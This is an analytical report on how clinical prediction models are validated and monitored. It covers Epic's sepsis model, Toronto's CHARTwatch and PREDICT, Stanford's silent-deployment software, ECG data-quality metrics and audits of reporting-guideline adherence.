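Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Epic built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

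In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63. According to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, 2,552 of the stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%) even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients. That is about 6,900 alerts to find 843 cases, so doctors would have had to assess roughly eight flagged patients for every one with sepsis. Doctors gave most of those 843 patients timely antibiotics anyway. Healthcare Innovation reports that the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received them in time.

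Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, and much of the gap seems to come from the label. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from University of Michigan IHPI, explains that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and tied the onset of sepsis to when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team used diagnostic criteria from two federal health agencies. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset differently.

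The definition of sepsis decides whether the model is useful. If sepsis is defined as beginning when a doctor treats it, a model can score well by recognising that a doctor is about to treat it. Epic's model took antibiotics as an input. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for the model's poor results elsewhere. A later Michigan study found that the model couldn't tell high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

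DC-Check's question 8, on noisy labels, might not have exposed this problem. Billing codes can agree well with doctors' decisions, so a team could truthfully have reported little noise. The STANDING Together question of whether a label stands in for something else comes closer to exposing it. DC-Check's question 6, on intended use, was also relevant, since hundreds of hospitals received a model from three health systems. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 encounters, that investigated why the model's performance varied so much.

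#### The second version

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began work on a new model in February 2021 and released it in August 2022 (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). The work started some months before the Michigan paper appeared, although the paper may have influenced it later. Epic adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. It also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before clinical use, according to documents obtained by STAT (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*).

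Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, all of which had tuned it to their own patients. To compare the sites, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
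| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This improves on the first version, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% on the same patients. But the thresholds don't transfer between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases.

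Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that hour without a blood count (last row of the table). At Michigan, the model produced no reliable score for nearly a third of the patients with sepsis.

The label still depends partly on doctors. As the researchers applied the consensus definition, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics. The alerts were live during the study, so an alert could prompt the orders that made it correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates hadn't risen after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

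*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by studying 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals while staff could not see the model's scores. The usual evaluation gives each patient one score, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This method gave an AUC of 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. An hour-by-hour evaluation of each stay, which compared the highest recent score with whether sepsis followed within eight hours, gave an AUC of 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

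The second calculation is closer to what a nurse experiences. The first selects hours based on when sepsis began, which nobody on the ward knows. It also discards false alarms from earlier in the stays of patients who later developed sepsis. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours, which hospitals do to spare their staff, reduced the hourly AUC to 0.53, hardly better than guessing, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later true one. These hospitals used the untuned version, and Wong and colleagues' own score-by-score AUCs were better, at 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon. But even there, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

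By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### CHARTwatch in Toronto

*From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes CHARTwatch, which predicts whether a general medical patient at St. Michael's Hospital will die there or go to intensive care. The hospital's general medicine service has 78 beds and about 4,000 admissions a year. The team split the service's admissions from April 2011 to December 2019 by date into training and validation sets, so the patients in the data were about as similar as possible to those CHARTwatch was meant for.

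The historical data contained obvious errors, including a maximum body temperature of 6,932 °C and a maximum systolic blood pressure of 16,070. The team trimmed every measurement at the 1st and 99th percentiles, a quick rule that needs no clinician. But the upper limit for temperature was 38.3 °C, so the rule also removes the difference between a mild fever and one of 40 °C. A doctor answering DC-Check's question about cleaning might have objected to that limit.

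In November 2019 the team started a *silent deployment*, running the model on live patient data without showing its output to clinicians. They planned to run it for four months, but it took about ten because of the pandemic. During that time the hospital's laboratory replaced its troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive one, and the team had to rescale the results. A statistical monitor might have missed this change, since the one Subasri and colleagues ran detected no shift after similar upgrades at two Toronto hospitals. Connections to the databases of medications and nursing notes were also unreliable, so the team dropped both sources, with no loss of performance. When Covid-19 arrived, the hospital moved patients between units and formed new clinical teams, and the developers had to make sure CHARTwatch still followed the right patients and alerted the right doctors.

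The AUC was 0.79 on live data from the silent period and 0.76 in the first 19 months of use. At the alert threshold the team chose, the positive predictive value fell more sharply, from 40% in validation to 31% in the silent period and 27% in use. Clinicians had recommended about two false alerts for each true one, and in use there were nearly three. Since there were still only 2.6 alerts a day among about 84 patients, the extra false alarms were probably bearable.

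A committee of doctors, nurses and data specialists monitors the system, at first weekly and now monthly. It reviews the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value, the number of alerts and what happened to patients in each risk group. It also checks whether staff measure vital signs every four hours after an alert, as the protocol requires. They did so after 65% of alerts in the first months and 74% by early 2022. DC-Check has no question about whether staff act on alerts, even though alerts can't help patients unless they do.

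The team has no settled method for retraining, because patients saved by an alert would count as low-risk in the new training data. The researchers are exploring substitute labels that would still mark these patients as high-risk.

Pou-Prom and colleagues also assessed their project against the ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice, which regulators in Canada, the United States and Britain published in 2021, and concluded that it met all ten. The principles can't have shaped the system, because it was fully running by October 2020. The team found that the principles didn't adequately cover silent testing, plans for downtime and staff involvement. The self-assessment also appears to be another case of a completed form that doesn't match the project it describes. It states that silent testing didn't overlap with the test data, but the rest of the paper says that the test data came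 from the silent period. This apparent mistake doesn't affect the results, because all of the test data are later than the training data.

#### Deaths before and after the launch

Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) compares 9,626 general medical patients from the 43 months before CHARTwatch with 4,023 from 19 months with it. Non-palliative deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, and the researchers estimated a 26% reduction in risk. The difference in percentages amounts to one fewer death per 200 patients, or about 20 over the 19 months. If the two percentages are treated as simple proportions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about one percentage point.

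The study had a comparison group of 8,470 admissions to specialist units without the system, and a 2026 review, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, classifies it as a controlled before-and-after study. The comparison helps rule out changes that affected the whole hospital. It is less useful for ruling out changes specific to general medicine, which reorganised to take most of the ward patients with Covid-19. The patients also seem to have differed between the two periods, as the model rated 17% of them high-risk in the earlier period and 12% in the later one.

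Non-palliative death is an awkward measure for CHARTwatch because the system emails the palliative care team a daily list of newly high-risk patients. If more dying patients receive palliative care as a result, non-palliative deaths can fall without anyone living longer.

*Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* summarises a later evaluation that weighted the two periods to make the patients comparable and again arrived at 2.1% and 1.6%. It found no significant change in total deaths or intensive-care transfers within any subgroup, though the small numbers made a change hard to detect. Staff recorded vital signs more often and gave more antibiotics. Among homeless patients, new orders recording what treatment a patient should receive in an emergency rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. The alerts and the protocol that came with them probably affected what staff did, and they may well have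 saved lives. The study can't separate the effect of the model from that of the protocol, much less isolate the effect of the careful data work behind the model.

### The software behind a silent deployment

A hospital needs special software to run a model on live patients without showing anyone its predictions. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes the software they built at Stanford. When a doctor signs an order for a blood test, the record system sends the patient's identifier to the model. The software fetches the patient's current data, calculates a prediction and stores it with the time and the inputs, but displays nothing. Once the actual result is available, a separate program pairs it with the prediction.

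A Stanford team built 12 models to predict whether a blood result would be abnormal and tested them on records from 2015 to 2021. It then ran them silently on live data for five weeks in early 2023. All 12 did worse on the live data, with AUCs lower by 0.01 to 0.08. The sodium model's AUC fell the most, from 0.79 to 0.71.

Some of the decline may be due to the model ageing, because more than a year had passed since the last training data. Corbin and colleagues also suspect a mismatch between the data used for development and the data in the live system. Developers work from a research database that copies the hospital record after several rounds of processing. An item can appear there as though it had been available at the time of prediction, even though it hadn't yet reached the live system, or it can have a different name or format in the two places. A date-based split of the research database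 would miss both problems, because the training and test sets would both contain them.

Another advantage of silent deployment is that nobody acts on the predictions, so a correct alert can't look false because it led to successful treatment. But this also means the hospital can't learn how staff will respond to the predictions. Pou-Prom and colleagues add that nobody has worked out how long a silent period should last. The computing can be cheap (Stanford's five weeks cost under $300), but the hospital also needs engineers, data scientists and people who know its record system.

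### PREDICT and the choice of alerts

The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto started its PREDICT programme in 2023 to build and run models for many clinical problems. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes what a project needs before anyone touches the data. A clinician must be willing to lead it, and the outcome must be important, fairly common and measurable in the record. Knowing a patient's risk must also change that patient's care. Predicting vomiting in children with cancer qualified because better use of anti-sickness drugs could help children at high risk.

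At first, clinicians filled in the intake form themselves. Many knew too little about machine learning to give answers that the programme could evaluate, so a data scientist now completes it with them. This is limited but unusually direct evidence that a checklist needs respondents with the knowledge to answer it. DC-Check is written for engineers, who may instead know too little about the ward.

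The programme draws its data from a central store of validated hospital records in 18 standard tables. When the hospital changes its record system, specialists can adjust the store once instead of leaving every project to discover the change. The store took a lot of time and money to build, and it suits only this hospital.

Central checking doesn't catch a badly chosen label. In one project, the team planned to predict which heart patients would die or receive a transplant. While exploring the data, they realised that every transplant recipient had already been on the waiting list, so the model would have been predicting something doctors largely knew. They changed the label to death or joining the waiting list. The team also records inputs by time of entry, because a nurse may take a temperature at 10:00 and enter it at 11:00, and a model running at 10:30 won't have it. They also look for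 inputs that seem too influential and remove suspicious ones to see what happens.

The programme lets clinicians choose the alert threshold by showing them the *number needed to alert*, the number of alerts for each true case found. This is 1 divided by the positive predictive value. Yan and colleagues give a hypothetical project with 930 patients over ten months, 205 of whom have the outcome:

| | Aiming for two alerts per true case | Aiming for three |
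|---|---|---|
| Alerts a month | 7 | 52 |
| Cases found | 39 | 162 |
| Cases missed | 166 | 43 |
| Positive predictive value | 54% | 31% |

Accepting three alerts per case found instead of two produces seven times as many alerts and finds four times as many cases. The additional 448 alerts find 123 additional cases, or one for every 3.6 alerts, which is worse than the overall average of about three. The right choice depends on what happens after an alert. The team may prefer seven alerts a month if each one sends a patient to a scarce specialist, but may accept fifty if the ward's own doctors can screen the patients first.

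After a silent trial, the clinical team decides whether a model goes live. Every night, the programme then compares inputs and predictions for the previous month's patients with the development data, and it tracks sensitivity and positive predictive value where outcomes are available. Yan and colleagues describe these procedures but do not report whether they improved patient outcomes.

### Five questions for the three systems

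The comparison below applies five questions adapted from DC-Check to the three teams' published accounts and to outside studies of Epic's model. None of the teams made this comparison, and nobody at Epic or the hospitals has checked the answers.

| | Epic sepsis model | CHARTwatch | PREDICT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the team define the label? | First version: billing codes, with onset tied to treatment. Second: consensus definition | Trained on death or transfer to intensive care, a step-up unit or palliative care; judged mainly on death or intensive care | Separately for each project, with clinicians |
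| Do the data match the intended use? | First version: three health systems for hundreds of hospitals. Second: hospitals can tune it | Same service at the same hospital | Same hospital, using only data available at the time |
| How did the team split the data? | Outside hospitals provided the most informative tests | By date, then live data | Validation set for the threshold, test set, then a silent trial |
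| Who monitors it? | Hospitals have to check it locally | A committee, now monthly | Nightly automated checks and the clinical team |
| What happens after a shift? | A new version in 2022, which many customers haven't adopted | Fixes to inputs and alerts; no settled way to retrain | Recalibration, retraining or retirement |

The two Toronto teams built models for their own hospitals, so the people who understood the model could hear about a new blood test or visit the ward. That advantage has little to do with the quality of their answers. Epic had the development data while its customers had the patients, so a checklist completed by either alone would have been incomplete. A small hospital without data scientists can't easily copy the Toronto arrangement, and may have to buy a model and test it as Michigan did.

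### Projects that used a named checklist

None of the three teams reports using DC-Check or another named process checklist. PREDICT's intake questionnaire comes closest, but the hospital wrote it for its own use. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline, when they wrote up their test of Epic's model.

Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the web found no published prediction project that reports using DC-Check. The closest is *CliMB* (2024), which presents a tool to help clinicians build prediction models. It cites DC-Check and acknowledges Nabeel Seedat for helpful discussions, so DC-Check's ideas may have influenced it, but it doesn't report completing the checklist. Teams may use DC-Check without reporting it.

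Researchers have published a few uses of other checklists. In *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis*, a Japanese team that built models to detect Covid-19 on CT scans says it based its whole process on a "KAIZEN checklist". The paper's summary table ticks each item and lists where the text covers it. The opening items, on identifying the type of study and writing a structured summary, belong to a reporting guideline. The table can't show which decisions the team would have made differently without the checklist.

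*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* applies its checklist to four well-known models for predicting hospital readmission within 30 days. Hospitals had used the models widely for over a decade, with little or no examination of bias. The review found several ways in which the models could perform worse for some groups. This is decent evidence that a structured review can find neglected problems in finished models. But the same people wrote and answered the checklist questions, and no second group reviewed the models without the checklist.

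*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (2026) describes a checklist that NHS staff wrote after deploying an AI system for detecting fractures. They based its questions on problems they had met while introducing the system. They have since tried the checklist on other projects, including one for chest disease, but sensibly don't count this as independent validation.

Most process checklists also grew out of known failures, so their questions will seem to fit a case like Epic's. The histories are more useful for showing when faults come to light. The transplant label looked wrong as soon as someone explored the data. The troponin change, the unreliable databases and most of CHARTwatch's extra false alerts showed up in the silent period, before staff were using the system. Nobody challenged Epic's label in print for about three years, until outsiders tested the model. A checklist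 might have led someone to find each of these faults earlier, but they were exposed by data exploration, silent running and outside testing, and a team with perfect written answers would still have had to do that work.

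## Measuring the answers on an ECG dataset

DC-Check's third question is whether the team has assessed the quality of its data. If the team answers with a number instead of a plain yes, anyone with the same data can check the answer by recalculating it. Researchers at the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), Germany's national measurement institute, have worked with several partners on which numbers a medical team might report. They tested these measures on a public dataset of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity.

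### From quality to 60 metrics

The researchers first needed a list of things to measure. Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, screened 5,408 studies and kept 120. These used 461 different terms for aspects of data quality, often without defining them. The researchers sorted the terms into 15 dimensions and five clusters:

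- *Measurement process* covers errors by devices and people, missing values and the credibility of the source. For example, two radiologists may outline the same tumour differently.
- *Timeliness* is whether the data are too old for the task. Cholesterol readings from 20 years ago can't show a patient's current risk of heart disease.
- *Representativeness* is whether the dataset resembles the patients the model is for. A model for all ages needs some patients under 30.
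- *Informativeness* is whether the data carry useful information without repeating it.
- *Consistency* covers formats, contradictions and differences between parts of the dataset. A scan can't show an abnormal left kidney in a patient who has already donated it.

Under this framework, a dataset is good or bad only for a particular use. A model trained on recordings with little noise may do badly on noisier recordings from a ward, so cleaner data aren't always better. Schwabe and colleagues called their categories "awareness dimensions" because they had listed what a team should think about but not how to measure it.

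Becker, Oppelt and colleagues supplied the measurements in *Metric Hub* (January 2026). They reorganised the framework into 26 dimensions, mostly by promoting former subdimensions, and judged that 14 of them could be assessed mainly with numbers. The other 12, including whether the data are relevant to the task, still depend largely on judgement. A group of 20 researchers collected 60 metrics for the 14 dimensions and wrote a card for each metric with its formula, range and known pitfalls.

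Calculating all 60 metrics would waste time, and many require information that a given dataset lacks. Becker and colleagues therefore drew a decision tree for each dimension, which a team can use to choose a suitable metric based on facts about its data.

### Accuracy without a reference

Their example dataset, PTB-XL, has 21,837 ten-second recordings from 18,885 patients. According to Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2022), in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, the recordings date from 1989 to 1996. The imagined model would sort them into diagnoses such as heart attack, enlarged heart muscle or normal. To choose a metric for accuracy, a team works through the tree:

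1. Is there a ground truth, meaning repeated measurements or a better reference instrument? If so, the team can measure agreement. One option is the Bland–Altman coefficient, which is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the differences between paired readings. If that standard deviation is 5 mmHg for blood pressure, about 95% of repeat readings differ by less than 10 mmHg. PTB-XL has no such reference.
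2. Is there a blank measurement? A laboratory can test a sample that contains none of the substance and use the result to work out the smallest amount the method can detect. PTB-XL has no blanks either.
3. The only metric left is entropy, as a stand-in for noise.

The card for entropy gives Shannon's formula,

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x),$$

which is zero when every value is the same and highest when all values are equally common. For the ECGs, Becker and colleagues used a different measure, *sample entropy*, which reflects how predictable a signal is. The software finds pairs of short stretches that nearly match, then extends each stretch by one point and counts how many pairs still match. If $B$ pairs match at first and $A$ of them still do afterwards, sample entropy is $-\ln(A/B)$. The average for PTB-XL was 0.10, which corresponds to about 90% of pairs still matching.

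Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that the recordings may be fairly clean, but concede that entropy isn't a classical measure of accuracy. It is a weak substitute because an ECG machine that reads every voltage 20% too high produces a signal just as regular as a correct one. A flat line from a detached electrode would score close to zero, the best possible result, while an irregular heartbeat could raise the entropy of a perfect recording.

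PTB-XL also has the data needed to check whether the substitute, entropy, rises with noise. Wagner and colleagues report that a technical expert went through all the recordings, and the dataset has fields for constant noise, bursts of noise, drift and electrode problems. Becker and colleagues don't report comparing entropy with those fields, and the tree doesn't include this check.

### Three distorted subsets

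The trees led to 16 metrics, covering ten of the 14 dimensions. Becker and colleagues calculated them for the whole dataset and for three subsets that they had distorted on purpose. The first had 4,000 men and 1,000 women. The second contained only recordings from one model of ECG machine, the CS-12. The third had 250 healthy recordings and 4,750 with other diagnoses. These are the results that changed most, along with the size of each set:

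| | Whole dataset | Sex distorted | Device distorted | Diagnosis distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 21,837 | 5,000 | 4,048 | 5,000 |
| Hill number for sex | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| Hill number for device | 5.59 | 5.13 | 1.00 | 5.04 |
| Imbalance ratio for diagnosis | 3.59 | 3.24 | 4.41 | 8.77 |
| Mean entropy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Difference between the sexes' data | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
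| Correlation of age with diagnosis | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The *Hill number* measures variety. If $p_i$ is the share of the dataset in category $i$, the Hill number of order $q$ is

$${}^{q}D=\Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

The published figures match $q=2$, for which the formula becomes 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For 4,000 men and 1,000 women, that is

$$\frac{1}{0.8^2+0.2^2}=\frac{1}{0.68}\approx1.47,$$

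and for an even split it is $1/(0.5^2+0.5^2)=2$. The result is an effective number of categories. That is an odd way to describe sex but a natural one for devices, where 5.59 means that the dataset is about as varied as one with five or six machines in equal use. A team has to state the order it used, because $q=1$ gives 1.65 for the same men and women, and $q=0$ simply counts the sexes present and gives 2. The number also doesn't show who is scarce. A dataset with 4,000 women and 1,000 men scores 1.47 as well.

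The *imbalance ratio* is the size of the largest diagnostic class divided by that of the smallest. In the current version of PTB-XL, the largest class has 9,514 normal recordings and the smallest has 2,649 recordings with enlarged heart muscle, so the ratio is 3.59. The metric's card requires classes that don't overlap, but a PTB-XL recording can have several diagnoses, so this use doesn't meet the requirement.

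Becker and colleagues conclude that their approach is sensitive to meaningful changes in the data. For sex, device and diagnosis, this is true almost by definition, since a measure of imbalance has to rise when someone makes the data less balanced. The subset's entropy was also bound to be higher, because they had chosen the CS-12 for having recordings with the highest mean entropy of any common device.

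Metrics that examine one attribute at a time can also miss the fault in the Covid-19 X-ray datasets. If half the patients are children without Covid-19 and half are adults with it, the Hill number for age group is 2 and the imbalance ratio is 1, both perfect scores. But age group and diagnosis are perfectly correlated. Metric Hub lists this correlation under *feature importance*, where a high value suggests a useful variable, so a person still has to recognize it as suspicious.

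### Numbers that need an explanation

The ages in PTB-XL had a range of 298 years. Becker and colleagues explain that the dataset's makers replaced the ages of very old patients with 300 to protect their privacy. Becker and colleagues put the cutoff at 99, but Wagner and colleagues give it as 89. The code also inflates the standard deviation. If 1.3% of recordings carry it, and the other ages average 60 with a standard deviation of 17, the overall standard deviation is 32, almost exactly the published figure. The interquartile range, which is also in the library, ignores the extremes and would have barely changed. The 2024 framework included outliers as a dimension, with a patient aged over 150 as its example, but the 2026 revision dropped it as a separate heading.

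Only 37% of the cells in PTB-XL's descriptive fields were filled in, partly because the 26 fields include details that apply to few patients, such as the stage of a heart attack. Lim, An and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Approach to Assessing the Completeness of Electronic Health Records*, found a more extreme case in the records of 1.8 million patients at a Korean hospital. One field was correctly empty in all 55 million rows of a table, because staff or software fill it in only when an entry becomes invalid. However, they considered the 23.8% of text observations that their rules flagged to be a real gap. The hospital's research database also had no table of doctors' notes, which a count of empty cells can't reveal.

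The score for currency, or how up to date the data are, depends mainly on an assumption. The formula is

$$Q=e^{-\text{decline rate}\times\text{age}},$$

and Becker and colleagues set the decline rate to $10^{-9}$. If age is in seconds, recordings about 32 years old score 0.36, as PTB-XL did. With a rate one tenth as high they would score 0.90, and with a rate ten times as high they would score practically nothing. A cardiologist might reasonably reply that a heart attack looks much the same on an ECG as it did in 1993, or that the treatment of heart attacks has changed which patients have one recorded. The formula helps with neither point.

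#### Labels and duplicates

Label noise got no score. With two independent readers, a team can calculate Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. If two cardiologists each call 90% of recordings normal and agree on 90%, chance alone would give 82% agreement, and kappa is only 0.44. Too many PTB-XL recordings had labels from a single annotator for Becker and colleagues to use such a metric. They call for new methods for this situation, which they expect to be common.

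Duplicate recordings in PTB-XL provided a small, accidental test of its labels. In 2022, Wagner and colleagues removed 38 recordings that were exact copies of others but that people had labelled as separate recordings. PhysioNet's *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset 1.0.3* includes a log of the 36 sets of copies, and the labels differed in 16 of them. In one set, a recording was labelled normal while its copy was labelled as having extra heartbeats from the ventricles. Some differences are minor, and the 36 sets can't give an error rate for the whole dataset because they weren't chosen at random, but they are more informative than a blank cell.

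Becker and colleagues used the older version, with all 21,837 recordings, and reported no duplicates. They probably missed the copies because these had different identifiers, so no two complete rows matched. According to the metric's card, though, a team must define what counts as a duplicate. The error matters a little for testing, because seven sets of duplicates had copies in both the training and held-out data under the recommended split.

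This mistake also shows why reporting numbers is useful. Becker and colleagues reported "0 duplicates", and an outsider can compare that number with the log and find that it is wrong. If they had written only that they had checked for duplicates, an outsider would have had no number to compare with the log.

### No threshold for good enough

If a team reports a Hill number of 1.47 for sex, nobody can say whether that is acceptable. A thousand women may be enough to detect a common heart rhythm disorder but far too few for a rare one that only ten of them have. Becker and colleagues set no thresholds and think universal ones are unlikely to exist, because the effect of each dimension depends on the use. Lim and colleagues similarly find no gold standard for the mix of patients in a dataset.

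Becker and colleagues propose looking for tipping points by making one aspect of the data steadily worse until the model starts to fail. They also suggest combining the metrics into an overall score, perhaps a weighted average, a set of traffic lights or a grade like the Nutri-Score on European food packaging. An average seems the worst of these, because a dataset with no women could still score well if it were perfectly complete. Traffic lights with a minimum for each metric would avoid that, but someone would have to set the minimums.

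Finding a tipping point is hard because the dimensions affect one another. In the device subset, the mix of diagnoses and the patients' ages changed along with the entropy. Becker and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the CS-12 is a noisier machine or whether hospitals used it on different patients. In the third subset, they altered only the diagnoses, yet the difference between the men's and women's data nearly doubled and the correlation between age and diagnosis halved. This contradicts their description of the metrics unrelated to each distortion as largely unchanged. To isolate the effect of sex on a model, a team would have to keep age, diagnosis, device and the number of recordings the same while varying the share of women.

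### Scores and model performance

Becker and colleagues trained no model, so their demonstration can't show that a dataset with better scores produces a better model. There is separate evidence that particular faults matter. The 2024 review included 77 papers on data for machine learning, many of which changed one property of the data, such as the number of examples or the share of wrong labels, and measured the effect. More data generally helped, with diminishing returns. These results haven't been linked to a set of scores that a team could calculate before training.

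Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on METRIC, came closer in October with *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*. They started from international (ISO) standards that define many metrics but don't include how to calculate them. One standard, for example, defines syntactic accuracy as the share of values that are syntactically accurate, but gives no method for deciding which ones are. Their five guidelines are to specify exactly what to count, work out whether the calculation needs outside information, get that information from clean reference data or an expert, put all scores on a common scale, and test each metric by adding known errors. They followed these guidelines to write software for 20 metrics.

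The last guideline proved valuable. Jung and colleagues corrupted half the values in selected columns of a table of hospital data. Dividing numbers by 100, as if someone had used the wrong unit, had no effect on a check of permitted ranges because the results stayed within range. Swapping values within a column hardly affected a check of permitted values because the swapped values were permitted too. One score improved as typing errors increased, because it is higher when more values are unique and most typing errors create a new value. A metric based on a language model detected both the swaps and the wrong units, but checking a table of 41 million rows with it would take about two weeks.

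They then used 745,380 synthetic patient records to train a model that predicts falls, and added a mixture of errors to the records they tested it on:

| Share of erroneous cells | 0% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's AUC | 0.879 | 0.856 | 0.776 |
| Values within the permitted range | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Values not missing | 0.583 | 0.535 | 0.340 |
| Permitted values | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.975 |
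| Records with nothing missing | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Most of the scores fell along with the AUC, but record completeness (last row) was useless because every record had a gap from the start. Wide tables tend to score low on this metric. If each of 44 columns is 95% complete and the gaps are independent, only about 10% of records have nothing missing.

The result supports better training data less than it appears to, because Jung and colleagues trained the model on the clean records and corrupted only the test records. The experiment therefore measured how a sound model performs on bad inputs, which is useful for monitoring, but it didn't test the effect of training on bad data. They also raised all the errors together, so the experiment can't show which score is the best warning of a decline.

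Most of the software's checks use a clean reference dataset to define what is normal, and few hospitals have one. A check of permitted values accepts any wrong value that also occurs in the reference and rejects any correct value that doesn't. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and also that the errors they added may not resemble real ones. A direct test would train the same model on real datasets with better and worse scores, then compare the results on the same new patients. Neither Jung's group nor Becker's has run such a test.

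## Audits of published studies before and after guidelines

Most of the quantitative evidence on checklists in medical AI comes from audits, in which reviewers compare published papers with a list of items they should report. These audits all concern reporting guidelines rather than process checklists such as DC-Check, which no published prediction project seems to report using. They show how much researchers disclose about their data, and a few compare papers from before and after a guideline appeared or a journal began to require one.

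### How reviewers score a paper

In an audit, reviewers search the literature for every paper on a topic, such as AI for detecting strokes on MRI scans. They read each paper and mark every guideline item as reported or not reported. A paper that reports 27 of 40 items has an adherence of 67.5%. An audit usually gives the average adherence across all papers and the share of papers that reported each item.

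Reviewers can score the same paper differently depending on whether they count checklist items that don't apply to it. Koçak, Köse and colleagues (2025), in *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, pooled 33 reviews that had used CLAIM, and only 18 of these had allowed for items that didn't apply to a study. In the 421 papers they could examine individually, the median paper reported 26 of CLAIM's 42 items, or 62%, but the median was 68% when they counted only the items that applied.

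Items with several parts cause larger differences. Suppose an item has five parts, and each paper has an independent 80% chance of including each part. If reviewers require all five, $0.8^5$, or 33%, of papers pass. If they require at least half, about 94% do. Koçak and colleagues counted partly reported items as reported, while reviewers in some other audits required every part.

Reviewers also have to judge whether a description is good enough, and having to make this judgment was among the most common complaints in the reviews that Koçak and colleagues pooled. In 28 of those reviews, more than one reviewer scored the papers, but only three of the 28 measured how well the reviewers agreed.

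### Bone tumours and dental implants

The largest single audit of imaging papers covers tumours of bone and soft tissue, which are rare and hard to diagnose. Spaanderman, Marzetti and colleagues (2025), in *AI in radiological imaging of soft-tissue and bone tumours*, scored 325 papers published between 2008 and July 2024. They used a version of CLAIM that they had divided into 53 items, and the average paper reported 55% of them:

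| Part of the paper | Items | Average adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 2 | 98% |
| Introduction | 3 | 70% |
| Methods: study design | 2 | 89% |
| Methods: data | 15 | 54% |
| Methods: source of the labels | 5 | 57% |
| Methods: splitting the data | 2 | 87% |
| Methods: intended sample size | 1 | 4% |
| Methods: model | 3 | 51% |
| Methods: training | 3 | 40% |
| Methods: evaluation | 7 | 38% |
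| Results | 5 | 52% |
| Discussion | 2 | 66% |
| Registration, protocol and funding | 3 | 39% |

The same papers averaged only 17% on FUTURE-AI, an international set of 30 recommendations for building trustworthy medical AI. No paper scored more than 11.5 out of 30, and five of the recommendations appeared in none of them. The average was 37% for fairness and 1% for traceability, which includes keeping logs and auditing a tool once it is in use.

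The 17% is not a fair measure of the papers' quality, because FUTURE-AI is recent and many of its recommendations are for tools close to clinical use, which the tools in these papers were not. But the papers averaged only 24% even on the items that FUTURE-AI strongly recommends for early research.

Both scores rose a little over the years. CLAIM appeared in 2020, so the guideline could have contributed to the rise, but Koçak and colleagues' findings make that less convincing. In the 421 papers they reviewed, adherence was higher after 2020 than before (p = 0.004), although the number of reported items did not differ significantly. They found no upward trend within the period since 2020, though one would be expected if researchers had gradually adopted the guideline.

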